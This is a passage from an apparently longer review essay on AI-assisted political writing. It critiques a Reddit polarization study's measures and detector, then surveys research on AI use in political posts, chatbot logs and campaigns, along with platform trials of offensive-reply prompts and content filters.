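Other results in the paper fit this explanation. The effect on slant was almost four times as large among less active liberal-leaning authors (0.0082) as among active ones (0.0022), and chance distorts averages over few comments the most. Wang and colleagues think less active people relied more on ChatGPT. But in the winter ChatGPT was released, those people's comments stayed about the same length, and a program for detecting AI text rated them slightly more human than before. The researchers also repeated the analysis with a false release date, a year before the real one. Slant moved by about the same amount in the opposite direction, which they took as evidence that no polarization was already under way. The drift after sorting would produce the same result.

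The measure of slant is also weak. Wang and colleagues compared it with seven other programs that judge political leaning, and each explained less than 0.1 per cent of the variation in the phrase scores.

Their evidence for the mechanism depends on identifying AI-assisted comments, and they had only an old detector, which OpenAI released in 2019. They classed the 30 per cent of comments that it scored as least human as AI-assisted, so the 30 per cent share is an assumption, not a measurement. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, looked for machine-written text in long comments on 51 Reddit forums from 2022 to 2024. In r/politics the share peaked at 1.28 per cent, in September 2023. They counted only comments that their detector gave at least a 99 per cent probability of being machine-written, so the true share was higher. Even if they missed nine in ten, it would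 have been about 13 per cent, still well below 30.

One comment in the Reddit data is known to be from ChatGPT because its author said so. The detector gave it a human score of 0.13. A quarter of all comments score below 0.009 and half score below 0.165, so this one probably falls on the human side of the cut-off. Comments on the AI side tend to be long and fluent, and a long comment about an article will repeat the article's phrases and pick up its slant, whoever wrote it. Running the same comparison on comments from 2021, before ChatGPT was released, would show how much of the pattern comes from comment length.

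The evidence for a fall in hostility is stronger, since hostility fell in the ChatGPT winter and not in the one before. The fall was small, about 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers describe the fall in toxicity as enough to move a median comment to the 20th percentile, but the median comment scores only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a tiny drop moves it below many other comments. Toxicity fell by about 1 per cent of its average score of 0.173, and in the main analysis this fall misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

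The United States also held midterm elections on 8 November 2022. The previous autumn was not a campaign season, so hostility on a political forum may have fallen because the campaign ended. The paper tests whether the election explains the change in slant but not whether it explains the change in hostility. If AI wrote few of the comments, the election is a likelier reason than ChatGPT for human writers to have calmed down. The study therefore shows an association between ChatGPT's arrival and a slightly more civil forum, but not that AI was the cause. The polarization in its title is probably a product of the method.

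### Who uses AI for politics

Later records suggest that people use AI less for political argument than for other kinds of writing. For *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector over 995,629 posts from June 2025 to February 2026 on the professional network LinkedIn. The fifth of posters who used AI most wrote about politics in 1.6 per cent of their posts, compared with 5.9 per cent for the fifth who used it least. In La Cava and colleagues' Reddit data, discussion forums, including r/politics, also had the least machine-written text, perhaps because people go there to give their own opinions.

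Chatbot logs show a similar pattern. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.3 million public logs and found that 3.9 per cent were political, counting any contact with government, such as a question about a benefit form. Of the political messages that users typed, 64.7 per cent asked for information, 13.0 per cent asked for help with writing and 9.4 per cent gave an opinion or argued. Some of the writing was for public agencies, so requests for help with a message to an opponent must make up less than 13.0 per cent. The logs come from people who agreed to share them or published their chats, and who may differ from other users.

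*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) examined websites, emails and X posts from 12,977 candidates for American office between 2023 and 2025. Its detector flagged AI use in 7.6 per cent of the texts and 3.7 per cent of the emails. Use rose from 2024 to 2025 in most kinds of race, and challengers used more AI than incumbents. Only one website disclosed AI content, and none of the 505 AI-flagged images checked by hand carried a label. The true figures may well be higher, since the tools flagged nothing from 48 per cent of the 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI, though much of that software was for logistics.

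Experiments find large penalties when AI use is disclosed, but voters who read this material usually have no way to know that AI wrote part of it. Those penalties are therefore a poor guide to how these voters respond today.

### Prompts and filters on working platforms

A precursor of Dana's assistant was a feature that Twitter tested in early 2021, before language models could reliably rewrite a message. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week randomized trial with 219,052 users. When someone in the treatment group was about to post a reply that Twitter's software judged offensive, a prompt asked whether they wanted to review it. Users sent 69 per cent of these replies anyway, revised 22 per cent and cancelled 9 per cent. The treatment group sent 6.4 per cent fewer offensive replies than the control group, and about as many replies in total.

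Many of the revisions were cosmetic. In a sample of 100, the writers had made 37 replies less offensive and 3 more offensive. In another 18, they had only hidden a swear word, usually behind asterisks.

The prompt left the rewriting to the writer, and there are signs that some people learned from it. In the treatment group, 12.9 per cent fewer users went on to write a fifth offensive reply. However, as people saw the prompt more often, they became more likely to send the reply unchanged. Other users' answers to the flagged messages were also slightly less likely to be offensive, at 2.9 per cent in the treatment group and 3.1 per cent in the control group. This is real-world evidence that softening one side's words can soften the reply, but the effect is slight.

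Filters hide messages from readers without changing the messages themselves. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomized trials of 100,000 users each on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours. The first, in 2022, hid comments only after somebody had reported them, and it cut views of offensive comments by 12 per cent. The second, in 2023 and 2024, scored posts as soon as they appeared and cut views of offensive ones by 95 per cent. Neither trial found a significant change in how often people visited, what they read or what they wrote, including how many insults they wrote.

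The trials were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 standard deviations, so the filters had very little effect on these behaviours. There may have been little to filter, since people in the first trial saw only about two reported comments a month among more than 300. Strangers arguing about guns encounter a much higher proportion of hostile messages. The trials also did not measure how people felt about their neighbours.

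The two Nextdoor trials come from university researchers. All three people who reported the Twitter test worked for Twitter, which paid for it, but they published their methods and unflattering results in detail. Much of the other evidence is company publicity. Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and others had launched similar prompts by 2021, and Katsaros and colleagues noted that none had shared detailed findings. Five years later, Grüning and Katsaros write that most public evidence on such tools is still in company blog posts and press interviews. Instagram's founder presented automatic filtering as a way to help people express themselves freely, but a filter of this kind on Nextdoor did not lead people to post more.

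Email programs now offer to rewrite messages in a kinder tone, and some apps for separated parents flag hostile wording before the sender sends a message. Companies can count how many suggestions people accept and how many flagged words they remove, but these counts don't measure whether the other parent felt better treated or whether the two argued less. A parent who learns which words trigger the warning may change only those words, as the Twitter users did with their asterisks.

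### Objections in surveys and behaviour in practice

In surveys, people tend to object to AI in politics. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. The contact came from either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot and aimed either to inform or to persuade.

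In both countries, respondents judged the chatbot less acceptable than a human, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid future campaigns. They disapproved similarly of open attempts to persuade them, even by a human. Willingness to take part in the conversation was the only outcome on which the chatbot did not do consistently worse, so people may disapprove of AI outreach and still answer it. But AI facilitation put people off joining a deliberation, so their reluctance may depend on how demanding the activity is.

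*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) cites a Swedish survey in which respondents worried that AI-generated misinformation would influence elections. Outside campaigns, Claessens and colleagues found that people also disapprove of AI help with personal messages. No survey described here asked whether people would want an AI assistant when arguing with a political opponent.

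People seem more accepting of AI in practice. Nearly half of Zhu and Molnar's participants had recently used AI on a message, and Röttger and colleagues' writers usually preferred the AI's paragraph despite their objections. Wu and colleagues compared LinkedIn posts by the same person and found that each 0.1 increase in a post's AI score (from 0 to 1) was associated with 1.5 per cent more reactions and comments. On X, readers can add corrections called Community Notes to other people's posts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a live test in which raters across the political spectrum rated notes by a language model more positively than notes by people, and thought them more neutral.

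The objections may still be sincere. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch told respondents that the campaigner was a machine, whereas LinkedIn readers usually have to guess. AI-assisted posts on LinkedIn were also longer and contained fewer links, which explained most of their extra engagement, and readers can click on a long post without approving of how its author wrote it. A correction is also not made on anyone's behalf, so raters may willingly accept one from a machine even if they would resent a machine-written apology from an opponent.

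### Scale, habit and who opts in

Experiments assign people to an assistant, so they provide little evidence about who would choose one. The records suggest that heavy users seldom post about politics. If so, an effect measured when researchers told people to argue about guns may apply to a small part of real use. Records also cover longer periods than a laboratory session can. Wu and colleagues followed 44,936 LinkedIn authors for a median of 123 days. Authors whose AI use increased posted 10.7 per cent more often in the second half of the period, compared with 4.5 per cent for those whose use decreased. Twitter had to repeat its prompts for weeks before it could see that people had started to ignore them.

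Records can also capture how people respond to events that researchers can't stage, such as an election. Zu compared conversations before and after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. Americans' political messages to chatbots became more opinionated, emotional and extreme, while messages from other countries did not change in this way. People seem to express their politics to chatbots most strongly when feelings run highest. If Cole turns to a chatbot on election night, he may be sparing Dana an ugly message or missing a conversation with her, and researchers can't tell which from his chat log.

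Researchers can find this out with experiments, because they can randomly assign one group to use the chatbot, keep the drafts that people discard, and ask both sides how they feel. Surveys reach people who would never volunteer for such a study, but most respondents have to imagine the encounter. The platform trials combined random assignment with ordinary use, but the researchers never asked message recipients what they thought of the other side.
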